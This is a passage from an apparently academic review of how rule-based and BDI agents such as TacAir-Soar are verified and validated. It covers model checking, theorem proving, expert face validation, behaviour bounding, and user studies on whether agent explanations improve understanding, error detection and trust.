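Whenever the robot believes that it can leave, it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. If a survivor is under the rubble and the sensors miss them, the robot can leave the person behind without violating this property. To prove something about the survivor, a verifier has to add two assumptions about the sensors:

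B found ⇒ found

B area_empty ⇒ area_empty

It then follows that

□(B can_leave ⇒ (found ∨ area_empty))

Now the robot leaves only if it has really found someone or the area is really empty. But in a collapsed building, the sensors may well be the part most likely to fail.

Dennis, Fisher and their colleagues chose this division because, they argue, nobody can model the real world exactly, so a proof about real outcomes always depends on assumptions. In a large model, users and even the people who built it may have trouble finding those assumptions. A proof about choices needs fewer of them, and engineers can state the remaining assumptions separately and test them by other means. Engineers often already trust the control system that flies the aircraft, and mainly want to know whether the agent will decide as a human operator would.

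The researchers also compare the agent with a human pilot. Safety assessments usually assume that pilots who have the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe. Nobody can examine every choice a pilot might make, but AJPF can do this for an agent. Investigators could then distinguish an accident caused by a false belief from one in which the agent chose an option it believed was dangerous. Fisher and colleagues consider ruling out such deliberately dangerous choices the most important part of verifying an autonomous system.

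This is a good reason to check choices separately, but it does not make the beliefs less important. Aviation authorities test pilots' eyesight as well as their judgement. The rover in the radioactive waste store could hit a drum it had failed to recognise, even if every choice it made was correct. Fisher and colleagues accept that someone must also analyse how accurate an agent's beliefs are, but leave this to other techniques. A monitor like the one for the cruise control would not necessarily help, because if it relied on the same sensors, it could not distinguish a missed drum from an empty path.

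Researchers can combine AJPF's results with proofs about other parts of a system. Dennis describes a platoon, a line of vehicles that automatically follow one another on a motorway. Her colleagues used AJPF to prove that a vehicle never starts to join the platoon unless it believes the leader has agreed. They used the model checker UPPAAL to prove that if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle ahead of its place has already made room. Together, these results suggest that no vehicle starts to join before there is room. This conclusion also requires that a vehicle never believes it has received an agreement when it has not.

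### Theorem proving for agents

Verifiers can also prove properties of an agent by logical deduction, without searching through its states. Jensen did this for the BDI language GOAL in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A person guides the proof, and the software checks that every step is valid. Jensen knew of no earlier work that used a proof assistant to verify agents of this kind.

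His example is an agent that has to collect a block. It starts in a drop zone, goes to a room, moves next to a block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. Jensen describes each action with a Hoare triple, which has the form {before} action {after}. For example,

{B in-dropzone ∧ ¬B holding} go-room {B in-room}

means that if the agent believes it is in the drop zone and does not believe it is holding a block, then after going to the room it believes it is in the room.

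To prove that the agent gets from one situation, *p*, to another, *q*, a verifier has to show two things:

1. Whenever *p* holds and *q* does not, every action either keeps *p* true or makes *q* true.
2. At least one action makes *q* true.

Jensen also assumes that the agent never permanently stops trying any of its actions. It must therefore eventually try the action that makes *q* true, and it stays in *p* until it reaches *q*. He proves this for each of the agent's five moves and chains the results together to show that the agent eventually believes it has collected the block.

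The example took about 1,100 lines of Isabelle code, in addition to 2,400 for the general framework. This is a lot of work for an agent with so few possible states that a model checker could search them all. Jensen concedes that the proofs can be tedious and that the software needs more automation. A failed proof attempt does not automatically produce a counterexample, so the person verifying the agent may not know whether the agent is wrong or the proof needs another idea.

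Theorem proving has the potential advantage that one proof can cover any number of cases. Dennis's team needed this when they verified a rescue rover that had to choose the position with the strongest heat signal. They wanted the result to hold for all positions, but their AJPF proof covered only the positions in their test environment. A theorem prover could in principle establish the general result. Jensen's framework cannot yet do so, because its logic cannot express "for every position". It also handles only one agent at a time.

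Jensen's proof does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs match the facts either. In his framework, only the agent's own actions change its beliefs, and each action has a fixed result. After the agent picks up a block, it always believes that it is holding one. If a real robot's gripper slipped, the robot could carry out every action in the proof and still return to the drop zone without a block.

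## Testing an agent's behaviour against experts and specifications

Model checkers and proof assistants need a written property to check. Many applied agents were mainly required to behave as a trained person would, which nobody could specify completely. Developers therefore had experts watch the agent run and judge its behaviour, a method known as face validation. Wallace (2009), in *Behavior Bounding*, argues that comparing such an agent's behaviour with an expert's is the only way to find out whether the design has succeeded.

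### How experts judged a simulated pilot

Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, describe how military experts judged TacAir-Soar, and Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, add some details. The procedure went roughly as follows:

1. The developers studied military documents and interviewed subject matter experts, who described missions and tactics as hierarchies of goals.
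2. They wrote rules from these descriptions and linked the rules to the documents and interviews behind them.
3. They ran simulations with different aircraft, missions and combat situations.
4. Experts watched the aircraft's manoeuvres, its use of weapons and its radio messages. They did not see its step-by-step reasoning.
5. The experts interpreted what they saw as tactics or as progress towards the mission's goals. If it fitted a plausible plan that a human expert would carry out, they judged it correct.

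Suppose an expert sees a fighter turn to one side of an approaching enemy and approves, recognising the turn as a way to gain lateral separation. But the expert has attributed that purpose to the turn, and would also have approved if a faulty rule had happened to send the fighter in that direction.

The experts may also share the developers' mistakes. According to Carey, the contractor Logicon RDA provided both knowledge acquisition and subject matter experts for the 1997 Synthetic Theater of War exercise. If the same people supply the knowledge and judge the result, their mistaken beliefs can enter the rules and then pass the test.

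### What the exercises showed

By 1997, TacAir-Soar had more than 4,500 rules and 400 operators. In that October's exercise, it ran for 48 hours and flew roughly 700 flights. This is evidence of reliability, but the number of flights does not show how many went as planned or how closely its pilots resembled human ones.

Observers examined the system more closely in July 1998, when it flew more than 200 sorties in RoadRunner, a five-day US Air Force training exercise. For the first time, its aircraft flew as friendly forces close to people in simulators. The simulators' detailed graphics and the tight formations let observers see faults that a more casual observer would miss. Nielsen and colleagues were pleased with the formation flying and tactical turns, but noticed that the aircraft corrected their course jerkily.

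In the first two days, TacAir-Soar's pilots shot down more aircraft than the human trainees did, but they were so busy chasing enemy fighters that they neglected their main missions of attacking airfields and air defences. Their rules were not necessarily at fault, because the strike aircraft had to defend themselves when their escorts failed to protect them, and as the trainees improved during the week, TacAir-Soar's aircraft almost always reached their targets. The number of kills measures how well a program fights, but not whether it fights as a person would.

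As evidence of humanlike behaviour, Nielsen and colleagues report that one pilot lost his flight leader in the confusion, joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft by mistake and followed it for some distance before an exercise controller intervened. This is weak evidence because it happened once, nobody had asked the pilot to tell human and automated aircraft apart, and he may have relied more on how the aircraft looked than on how it flew. A stronger test would have pilots watch both kinds of aircraft and guess which were automated, then compare their success rate with chance.

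The agents were easier to recognise as programs over the radio. *Communication with Intelligent Agents*, by Nielsen, Koss and colleagues, acknowledges that the synthetic voices sounded like a computer, although some users found it helpful in training to know which pilots were automated. The agents understood only messages that fitted one of over 200 templates, based on the brief standard phrases that the military teaches its pilots. Jones and Laird remark that communication broke down when an agent had to talk to a person, and that no human sticks to the standard phrases in real combat. An agent that followed the written standard perfectly would therefore not sound like a pilot in combat.

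A similar case occurred in a demonstration later in 1998, when a human leader ordered his automated wingman, which had drifted out of sight, to turn to a heading of 270 degrees. The wingman asked him to authenticate the order and kept flying straight, because procedure required it to verify unknown directives. A human wingman who recognised the leader's voice might have turned without asking.

### Where watching falls short

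TacAir-Soar's runs were hard to reproduce, which complicated both testing and repair. If a fault did not reappear after a developer changed a rule, the change may have fixed it, or the situation that caused it may not have recurred. Tambe, Johnson and colleagues (1995) also note in *Intelligent Agents for Interactive Simulation Environments* that they were generally less free than researchers in some other settings to arrange the simulation in advance or instrument it for experiments.

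Rare situations are a problem even when runs are repeatable. Wallace points out that developers have usually corrected the obvious faults before validation begins, so the remaining ones appear only occasionally. An expert and a developer then spend much of their time watching correct behaviour. Watching for longer will not help if the exercises never include the situation that triggers a fault.

Experts may also disagree, as they did about Army doctrine in Full Spectrum Command, and one expert may do the same task differently on different days. The standard of "a plausible plan" is loose enough to allow for this variety, but two experts applying it could reach opposite verdicts on the same flight. Developers could have several experts judge the same recordings separately and count how often they agree. Otherwise, it is hard to know whether a favourable verdict reflects the agent or the choice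 of expert.

An agent can act correctly for a wrong reason, as the careless rifleman did. Jones and Laird concede that appropriate behaviour at this level does not show that an agent reasons as a person does. They argue that other requirements, such as realistic cockpit inputs and severe time limits, pushed TacAir-Soar's design towards human reasoning. That may be true of the general design, but meeting those requirements would not reveal an individual bad rule. The experts who watched TacAir-Soar asked for a better view of what went into its decisions, so the developers built a display of each pilot's awareness of the situation.

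### How behaviour bounding works

Wallace and Laird (2003), in *Behavior Bounding*, introduced a way to automate part of the comparison between an agent and an expert, and Wallace developed it in his longer article of the same name. The method starts with recordings, or traces, of the expert and the agent doing the same task. Each trace lists the state of the environment, the current goals of the expert or agent, and each action. A Soar agent can write its goals to a file, but a human expert has to state them aloud during the task or straight afterwards.

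The program merges the expert's traces into a tree with goals at the top and actions at the bottom. The tree shows which steps a goal always requires, which steps must come before others, and what values the steps can take. The tree initially permits only what the expert did in the first trace, and each later trace removes the restrictions that the expert did not follow.

Wallace's example is a pilot with the goal of reaching a waypoint. In the first trace, the expert sets the altitude, computes the heading and then sets the heading. In the second, the expert computes the heading before setting the altitude. The program therefore drops the order of those two steps, but still requires both to come before setting the heading. Here is how it would judge four possible agents:

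| Order in the agent's trace | Result |
|---|---|
| set altitude, compute heading, set heading | permitted |
| compute heading, set altitude, set heading | permitted |
| set altitude, set heading, compute heading | forbidden |
| compute heading, set heading, set altitude | forbidden |

The third agent has made a real error, because it sets a heading before working out what the heading should be. The fourth agent's apparent error may be a false alarm, because it may be equally correct to set the altitude last, even though the expert didn't do so in either trace.

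Behaviour bounding gets its name from two boundaries. The strict boundary is the tree with all its restrictions, and an agent that stays within it is probably correct. The loose boundary is the same tree without the restrictions, so it shows only which steps can belong to which goals. Both forbidden agents fall between the strict and loose boundaries, where behaviour is probably wrong. If an agent contacted the control tower as part of reaching the waypoint, which the expert never did, it would fall outside even the loose boundary, and Wallace would count it as definitely wrong.

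The loose boundary alone excludes a great many orders of actions. If a tree splits in two at each of four levels, its 16 actions can occur in about 21 trillion orders, but only about 33,000 of these, or one in 640 million, complete each goal before starting the next. This figure exaggerates the practical benefit, since a working agent would be unlikely to produce most of the excluded orders.

Because the traces include goals, the method can catch some errors that an observer would miss. Suppose expert riflemen always record "check the rules of engagement" as a step before firing. The careless rifleman would fail the comparison even when his shot was permitted. But if the check were only a condition inside a rule, it would not appear in the trace, and the method could not detect its absence.

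The method saves effort by treating goals as independent. If a task has two goals and the expert can achieve each in four ways, four well-chosen traces can cover all 16 combinations. But some of those combinations may be wrong. If an expert always drops bombs after a low approach and always fires missiles after a high one, the tree would also accept an agent that approached low and fired missiles.

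Wallace gives a formula for how many traces the program needs. For a tree with N nodes, m traces are enough to keep the error rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (1/ε) × [(N² + N) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)]

Wallace considers this efficient because the number of traces required grows with the square of N rather than exponentially. With 44 nodes and both ε and δ set to 0.05, the formula still gives a large number, about 27,500 traces. This is a worst case, because the formula allows for an ordering between any two nodes, whereas the tree orders only steps under the same goal. The formula also assumes that a tree can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and that future situations come from the same mix as the traces.

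### Errors missed and false alarms

To test the method, Wallace used a correct Soar agent as the expert and made flawed copies by changing its rules at random. He then catalogued the errors in their traces by hand. He compared the method with two simpler ones. One counts the changes needed to turn the agent's sequence of actions into the expert's, and the other does the same for goals.

| | Finding an object | Urban combat |
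|---|---|---|
| Environment | a grid where only the agent causes changes | a 3-D video game with frequent outside events |
| Goals and actions in the tree | 32 | 44 |
| Goals and actions in a trace | about 20 to 30 | 30 to 200 |
| Groups of experiments | 7 | 6 |
| Groups in which behaviour bounding missed every error | 1 | 2 |

In the first environment, behaviour bounding matched or beat the simpler methods in all but one group. In that group, the expert achieved a goal by doing A-B-A or A-B, but never B-A. Because A came both before and after B, the program dropped the ordering and accepted an agent that did B first. The simpler method that compared goals caught this error easily.

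The urban combat results were less impressive. In the four groups where behaviour bounding found errors, it averaged 0.18 errors per reported difference, so at least four out of five reported differences were false alarms. Many came from actions that the agent could take at any time, whatever its current goal. When Wallace ignored these actions, the average rose to 0.35, but the method would then miss any errors in them. The simpler methods produced far more false alarms.

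The experts in these tests were programs that reported their goals accurately. Human experts may forget or misdescribe their goals, so the tests left out some of the difficulties of working with people. Wallace also acknowledges that his random changes may differ from the mistakes programmers make.

Wallace then asked five experienced Soar programmers to repair two agents each, one using behaviour bounding's report and one using their usual tools. Each agent differed by one rule from a correct agent with 78 rules. The programmers found the faults significantly faster with the report (p = 0.0006), but changing the rules took about as long either way. Wallace had chosen faults that he thought would favour the method, so the benefit may not be as large for other faults. Both flawed agents still found the object they were looking for, so a test of only the final result would have missed the faults.

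### Situations outside the design

A clean result from any of these tests applies to the situations in the test set, and with less certainty to similar ones. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, consider what happens beyond them. They use the term "design scope" for the range of situations that an agent's builders assumed it would meet. They distinguish three ways a situation can fall outside it. The fighter examples below are invented:

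| What is unfamiliar | Their example | A fighter pilot's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A combination or range of familiar features | A self-driving car trained at under 100 mph has to go much faster. | Ten aircraft approach at once, but no test had more than four. |
| A feature for which the agent has no category | A lane-following system meets snow for the first time. | An airliner appears, but the rules cover only military aircraft. |
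| Something the sensors cannot distinguish | A car near a volcano cannot tell lava from rock. | A decoy looks like an aircraft on radar. |

Behaviour bounding could miss the second and third kinds completely. A pilot that mistook an airliner for a bomber might carry out every step of an interception in the right order. Its trace would stay within the expert's boundaries because the tree mostly records steps and their order, and the pilot's error is in identifying the aircraft.

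Wray and colleagues list eight requirements for an agent in such situations. For example, it should usually survive the first encounter, react in the time available, continue its mission and improve after a few similar events. They conclude that no existing approach meets all eight. If an unmanned aircraft returns to base whenever it meets something unfamiliar, it abandons its mission, and someone still has to decide in advance what should trigger the return. A robot that replans until a time limit and then falls back on a default comes closer to meeting the requirements, but a fixed limit may be too long in an emergency and too short when there is no hurry.

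Wray and colleagues based their proposal on psychological theories of how people appraise events. The agent would rate any situation on general qualities, such as how new and urgent it is and how much control the agent has, and use the ratings to choose how to decide. It might act at once if the situation was new and threatening, but investigate if there was time. The main argument for this design is that people generally cope well with unfamiliar situations. Wray and colleagues had not built such an agent, so it remains to be shown that these ratings would give a program the same ability.

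They also expect that testing such an agent will require new ways to generate unfamiliar situations of all three kinds. Once developers know about a test situation, they can write rules for it, which brings it within the design scope. Independent testers could keep their scenarios secret until the agent was finished, but each scenario would be a fair test of unfamiliarity only once.

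## Whether explanations helped the people who used them

The experts who watched TacAir-Soar wanted a better view of its decisions. Few researchers studied people using such a view to find out whether it helped. Those who did measured different things, and a good result on one measure can easily be mistaken for a good result on another.

### Five outcomes that are easily confused

Suppose an instructor is watching a simulated fighter that begins an interception too early, against its rules of engagement. The instructor asks why, and a program explains the decision. The explanation could succeed in five ways:

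- Liking: the instructor finds the explanation clear, or prefers it to another one.
- Understanding: the instructor can correctly state why the fighter acted, or predict what it will do next.
- Detecting errors: the instructor notices that the interception began too early, and does not object to one that began at the right time.
- Performance: the instructor does a job better or faster, such as teaching a class or flying alongside the fighter.
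- Appropriate trust: the instructor relies on the fighter when it is right, and stops relying on it when it is wrong.

An explanation can please users, help them understand a decision, help them catch errors or speed up their work, but none of these guarantees the others. People may like a fluent explanation that is false. An instructor may understand exactly why a fighter attacked and still not notice that the attack was an error, because that also requires knowing the rules of engagement. Someone who catches every error may take longer to do the job because they have to read the explanations.

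Researchers can test people's understanding or ask them to rate it, and the results may differ. A person who rates their understanding at six out of seven may feel they understand more than they do.

### What pilots and other users asked

Debrief finds a simulated pilot's reasons by rerunning its decisions. Johnson tried it out with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve in formative sessions, which were meant to improve the system during development. The pilots' questions led Johnson to improve it by adding explanations of beliefs. The pilots wanted to know how the simulated pilot was thinking and cared little about Debrief's clumsy English.

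Johnson concluded that the explanations were "extremely helpful" for validating the agent and building confidence in it. He did not report how many pilots took part, what they had to do, or whether any of them found a fault. He also described no comparison with pilots who watched the same missions without Debrief. The sessions are therefore better evidence of what pilots want to ask than of whether the answers helped them.

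In 2002, Avraamides and Ritter collected questions more systematically by studying people using an early version of the VISTA display, which showed a TacAir-Soar pilot's goals and view of the situation but did not yet explain them. Taylor and colleagues used this study as a baseline for the kinds of question people ask, and designed some of VISTA's explanations to answer questions from it. Haynes, Ritter and two colleagues analysed the same study in more depth, sorting the questions into types and relating them to earlier research on explanation.

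Lists of questions can keep developers from building explanations that nobody wants. The menu in Full Spectrum Command, for example, had no "why" questions, a gap that a study of what people ask might have revealed. But a question shows only what someone wanted to know, not whether the answer would have helped them do anything. People also tend to ask about behaviour that looks odd. The careless rifleman's permitted shot looks normal, so few observers may think to ask the question that would expose his fault.

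### Finding a pilot's mistakes with VISTA

In 2006, Taylor and colleagues tested whether people could use VISTA to find faults. Six of the 12 participants were system testers, who had not built intelligent agents and did not know how the simulated pilot was supposed to behave. The other six were knowledge engineers with extensive experience programming agents for air combat. No subject matter experts were available. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned three people to VISTA's full display and three to a reduced one similar to what testers normally see in a military simulation.

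| Information | Reduced display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| altitude, speed and heading of both aircraft | yes | yes |
| weapons, routes, and controls for rewinding | yes | yes |
| range and bearing of the enemy | no | yes |
| the pilot's goals | no | yes |
| explanations of the situation, and of particular goals and objects | no | yes |
| mission milestones | no | yes |

Participants first studied a description of how the pilot should carry out an interception, including the decisions it should make, and answered questions about it. They then watched three recorded flights in random order:

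- In scenario A, the pilot carried out the interception correctly.
- In scenario B, it chose the wrong missile for the target.
- In scenario C, it began the interception too early under its rules of engagement.

Participants answered questions about each flight while using the display, and answered more after all three. The flights were recordings, so everyone judged the same behaviour. Including a correct flight was also a good idea, because otherwise someone who reported a fault every time would have got a perfect score.

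Most participants did well with either display when they could see the pilot's decisions from the aircraft's behavior. People with the full display were better at describing decisions that weren't visible in its behavior, more accurate about times and distances, and more consistent from one flight to the next. Most of them were also much more consistent at detecting errors. Taylor and colleagues noted that errors were hard or impossible to see when the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons.

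Taylor and colleagues reported these results without scores, so readers cannot tell how many people missed each fault or whether anyone wrongly objected to the correct flight.

The explanations may not have caused all of the improvement, because the full display also contained more data. Someone who can see the enemy's range on the screen will probably judge distances more accurately even without explanations, and may more easily notice that an interception began too early. People can also describe a pilot's goals more easily when the display lists them. A third group with the extra data but no explanations would have helped to separate the two effects.

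The groups were also too small for the testers' results alone to provide much evidence about the full display. For a single fault, the strongest possible result in its favour would be that all three testers with the full display found the fault and all three with the reduced display missed it. There are 20 ways to divide six people between the two displays, three to each, so if the display made no difference, this split would still occur by chance 5 per cent of the time.

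Combining testers and engineers gives six people for each display, which is better but still not many. Suppose everyone with the full display found the fault, and only three of the six with the reduced display did. If the display made no difference, all three misses would still fall in the reduced group about 9 per cent of the time:

C(6,3) / C(12,3) = 20 / 220 ≈ 0.09

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. In this example the display would have doubled the rate of detection, but the result could easily be due to chance.

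Groups this small can show that a task is workable and that a large effect is worth looking for, but they cannot reliably estimate the size of that effect. They are even less suited to showing that two kinds of user are equally good. Taylor and colleagues found surprisingly few differences between testers and engineers, and attributed this to the simple task and the participants' similar backgrounds. With six people of each kind, they could also have missed a real difference.

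### Why a popular training game is not evidence for explanation

Full Spectrum Command, the infantry game in which players can question their simulated soldiers about their platoon, has the most favourable figures of any of these systems. The Army Research Institute evaluated it as a teaching tool in 2003, with soldiers who had used it in a course for infantry captains at Fort Benning. Van Lent and colleagues report that 88 per cent of these soldiers rated its realism as excellent or adequate. Sixty per cent thought it had high training value, and 18 per cent thought it had little or none. The soldiers said realism mattered most in the behaviour of their own troops, followed by that of the enemy.

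Van Lent and colleagues inferred that the soldiers had watched the software's behaviour closely and that most had found it acceptable. They also said that the evaluation was not designed to test the explanation system and that there was no mention of the system in the results. They planned a separate evaluation to test it.

The favourable ratings don't show whether the explanations helped, because soldiers rated the whole game, including planning a mission, commanding it and replaying it afterwards. A soldier could have given the game top marks without ever opening the menu of questions. To measure the menu's effect, the evaluators would have needed to compare these soldiers with others who played without it.

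The ratings also do not show how much the soldiers learned. The soldiers judged the training value themselves, and a game can be absorbing without making anyone a better commander. Even the realism figure may be unreliable, because players could not see where the software departed from Army doctrine.

### Which reasons people say they want

Harbers and colleagues studied which kind of explanation people preferred. Their virtual characters choose actions from a tree of goals, so a program can explain an action by naming a goal above it in the tree or a belief that allowed it.

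In the first of three studies, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy played a 20-minute scenario about a fire on board a ship. They then wrote explanations for 12 of the characters' actions, as they would for a trainee. All 88 explanations were short, with 62 containing a single goal or belief and 26 containing two. The instructors then chose the most useful of four ready-made explanations for each action.

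In the second study, 20 people who knew nothing about firefighting read about a house fire and chose from four explanations for each of 16 actions by the leading firefighter. The two kinds of action common to both studies were those that could be done in any order and those that had to be done in a fixed order. The percentages below show how often each group chose each kind of explanation for these actions.

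| Order of the actions | Group | Goal directly above | Goal two levels above | Belief that allowed the action | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any order | instructors | 33 | 50 | 13 | 4 |
| any order | novices | 25 | 16 | 50 | 9 |
| fixed order | instructors | 51 | 21 | 28 | 0 |
| fixed order | novices | 43 | 14 | 34 | 10 |

Overall, the instructors tended to choose goals and the novices beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices have more trouble working out what a firefighter believes, while experts may concentrate on the bigger picture. This is plausible, but the table shows that the two groups hardly differed over actions in a fixed order. Much of the novices' preference for beliefs came from two other kinds of action, which the instructors never judged. For these, the novices chose beliefs 85 and 97 per cent of the time. The "other" option also differed between the two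 studies.

Instructors and novices disagreed about how to explain actions that could come in any order, and their preferences don't show which explanation teaches more. Instructors have seen what trainees misunderstand, but they may have forgotten what it is like not to know the task. Novices can't tell what they will need later, although they know what puzzles them now. To find out which explanation teaches more, a researcher would have to give trainees different explanations and test what they learned. Harbers and colleagues planned to start by comparing trainees who received explanations with trainees who did not.

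In the third study by Harbers and colleagues, thirty people familiar with making pancakes rated explanations of a virtual cook's actions for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Ten rated explanations that named the goal directly above the action, ten rated ones that named a belief, and ten rated ones that named the cook's next goal or action. Goals scored higher than beliefs for every kind of action. The highest average for any pairing of explanation and action type was 3.4, for the next goal or action when the steps could come in any order. Harbers and colleagues took 2.5 as the average of the scale, but its midpoint is 3, so even the best explanations scored only a little above the middle.

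One reason may be that each explanation contained only one item. When the same people could pick reasons from the cook's goal tree themselves, they picked 1.7 on average and often combined a belief with a goal. This supports Harbers and colleagues' advice that designers name both, but only by showing what people preferred. Nobody had yet measured how the combination affected trainees.

### A team that felt better informed but worked no faster

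In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues also measured performance. They expected people to coordinate better with an agent that explained itself, because people would find it more predictable and trust it more.

Sixteen people each worked with a software agent to deliver six coloured blocks in a set order, as quickly as possible. The blocks were spread over several rooms. Neither partner could see the other or look into a room from outside, so they had to exchange messages to avoid searching the same room twice or fetching the same block. Everyone did the task once with explanations and once without, and half started with explanations.

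The agent always reported what it saw and did. With explanations switched on, it added its goal. For example, instead of reporting that it was going to Room B3, it reported that it was going there to search for an orange block. The main results were:

| Measure | With explanations | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| average time to finish | 596 seconds | 593 seconds | 0.95 |
| "I had a good idea of what the agent was doing" (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.1 | 0.03 |
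| "I understood the reasons behind the agent's behavior" (1 to 7) | 5.9 | 5.7 | 0.65 |
| rating of the team's effectiveness (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.41 |

With explanations, people felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing, but the team was no faster. People also preferred the longer messages. Fifteen of the 16 thought the agent provided just enough information when it gave explanations, compared with six when it didn't.

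It is odd that their sense of the agent's reasons barely changed, because the explanations were supposed to convey reasons. The task may have been too easy for them to matter. When an agent is collecting blocks in a known order, its partner can usually guess why it is entering a room. Harbers and colleagues mention this possibility, and four others:

- People may have lost as much time reading the explanations as they gained from them.
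- They may have assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, and so had little to learn about it.
- Luck in finding blocks, and confusion between colours such as yellow and light green, may have hidden the effect.
- Goals alone may have been too little, and information about the agent's strategy might have helped more.

The researchers thought more participants would be unlikely to change the result, because the two average times were so close. But individual times varied widely, with standard deviations of 118 and 81 seconds, so with only 16 people they could easily have missed a difference of half a minute. The experiment is good evidence against a large improvement on this task, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

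Harbers and colleagues also compared people's ratings of performance with the teams' actual performance, and several of the correlations were negative. With explanations, for example, the correlation for ratings of the team was −0.55. They concluded that people were poor judges of performance. However, they measured performance by the time taken and do not make clear whether they reversed the times before calculating the correlations. If they did not, a negative correlation would mean that people gave faster teams higher ratings, and so judged rather well.

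They did not measure trust, although it was half of their reason for expecting an improvement. They left it for later experiments.

### Trust, and whether the agent deserved it

Trust is harder to study than speed because more of it is not always better. Suppose people rate their trust in a simulated pilot from 1 to 5, some after flights in which it was right and some after flights in which it was wrong. A simple measure of appropriate trust is the difference between the two averages:

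appropriate trust = average trust when right − average trust when wrong

With one explanation program, the averages might be 4.5 and 4.4, a difference of 0.1. With another, they might be 4.0 and 2.0, a difference of 2.0. People trust the pilot more with the first program but are much better at telling when to trust it with the second. (These figures are invented.)

In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) interviewed people testing CALO, the office assistant that learned new procedures, to find out what affects users' willingness to trust such an agent. Few people had studied this. The questions that CALO's explanation program, ICEE, could answer were already based on an early study of trust.

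Interviews suit this purpose because users can raise concerns that a researcher would not have thought to ask about. They are less useful for finding out whether users trust an agent too much or too little. People may sincerely say they would trust CALO more if it named its sources, and then accept a bad procedure because it came with a source. Researchers can discover this only by observing what users do when the agent is wrong.

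The largest of these studies is Winikoff's 2026 experiment on contrastive explanations, which explain why an agent did one thing instead of another. He recruited participants online and received 161 responses. He excluded 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, which left 104.

Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. Each scenario described the situation and what the system did. One group also received a full explanation, another a contrastive one, and the third none. All participants rated their trust in the system and judged whether it had done what it should. At the end, everyone saw the full and contrastive explanations side by side and chose between them.

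Preferences depended on the scenario. People preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. Trust was more consistent. These are the median ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| System | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| search-and-rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

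(Elsewhere in the paper, Winikoff gives the two medians for full explanations the other way round, but the order of the three groups stays the same.)

People who received contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people who received full ones. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who received no explanation. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people with none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations put people off. He cites an earlier study of a health application for children with diabetes, in which people were less likely to follow the system's recommendations when it explained them.

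A mismatch in some of the drone's full explanations may be a simpler reason for part of the difference. In two of the drone scenarios, the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation included "I have a task to guide the first responder", which the contrastive explanation left out. Some participants may have rated the drone lower because its explanation seemed to be about a different job. This could not have affected the result for the pancake robot, where the evidence for a difference was stronger (p = 0.009, compared with 0.04 for the drone).

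The evidence on understanding is thinner. Winikoff asked people how well they understood the system and did not test them. Contrastive explanations produced significantly higher ratings than full ones in only one of the six scenarios, with a p-value of 0.04. If explanations made no difference and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

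or about one in four.

The experiment also does not show whether the extra trust was appropriate. Winikoff considered both systems trustworthy, and all six actions were reasonable, so he counted higher trust as an improvement. But an explanation that persuaded people to trust anything would also have counted as an improvement. To distinguish the two, he would have needed scenarios in which the robot or the drone made a mistake. Taylor and colleagues had such scenarios, with the wrong missile and the early interception, but did not report how much participants trusted the pilot. A researcher could combine the two designs by showing people correct and faulty flights, with and without explanations, and measuring trust after each. Adding false explanations would also test whether they can keep people from noticing a fault.

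### Which study measured which outcome

A dash means that the researchers reported no measure of that outcome for explanations.

| Study | Liking | Understanding | Detecting errors | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson: Debrief with Navy reserve pilots | informal opinions | – | – | – | informal reports of confidence |
| Avraamides and Ritter: questions about a display | – | – | – | – | – |
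| Taylor and colleagues: VISTA, 12 people | – | tested | tested | – | – |
| Army Research Institute: Full Spectrum Command | – (rated the whole game) | – | – | – | – |
| Harbers and colleagues: three studies, 58 people | choices and ratings | – | – | – | – |
| Harbers and colleagues: block task, 16 people | opinions on amount of information | self-rated | – | time to finish | – |
| Glass and colleagues: CALO's test users | – | – | – | – | users' views |
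| Winikoff: contrastive explanations, 104 people | choices and ratings | self-rated | – (no faulty actions) | – | amount of trust, not whether it was appropriate |
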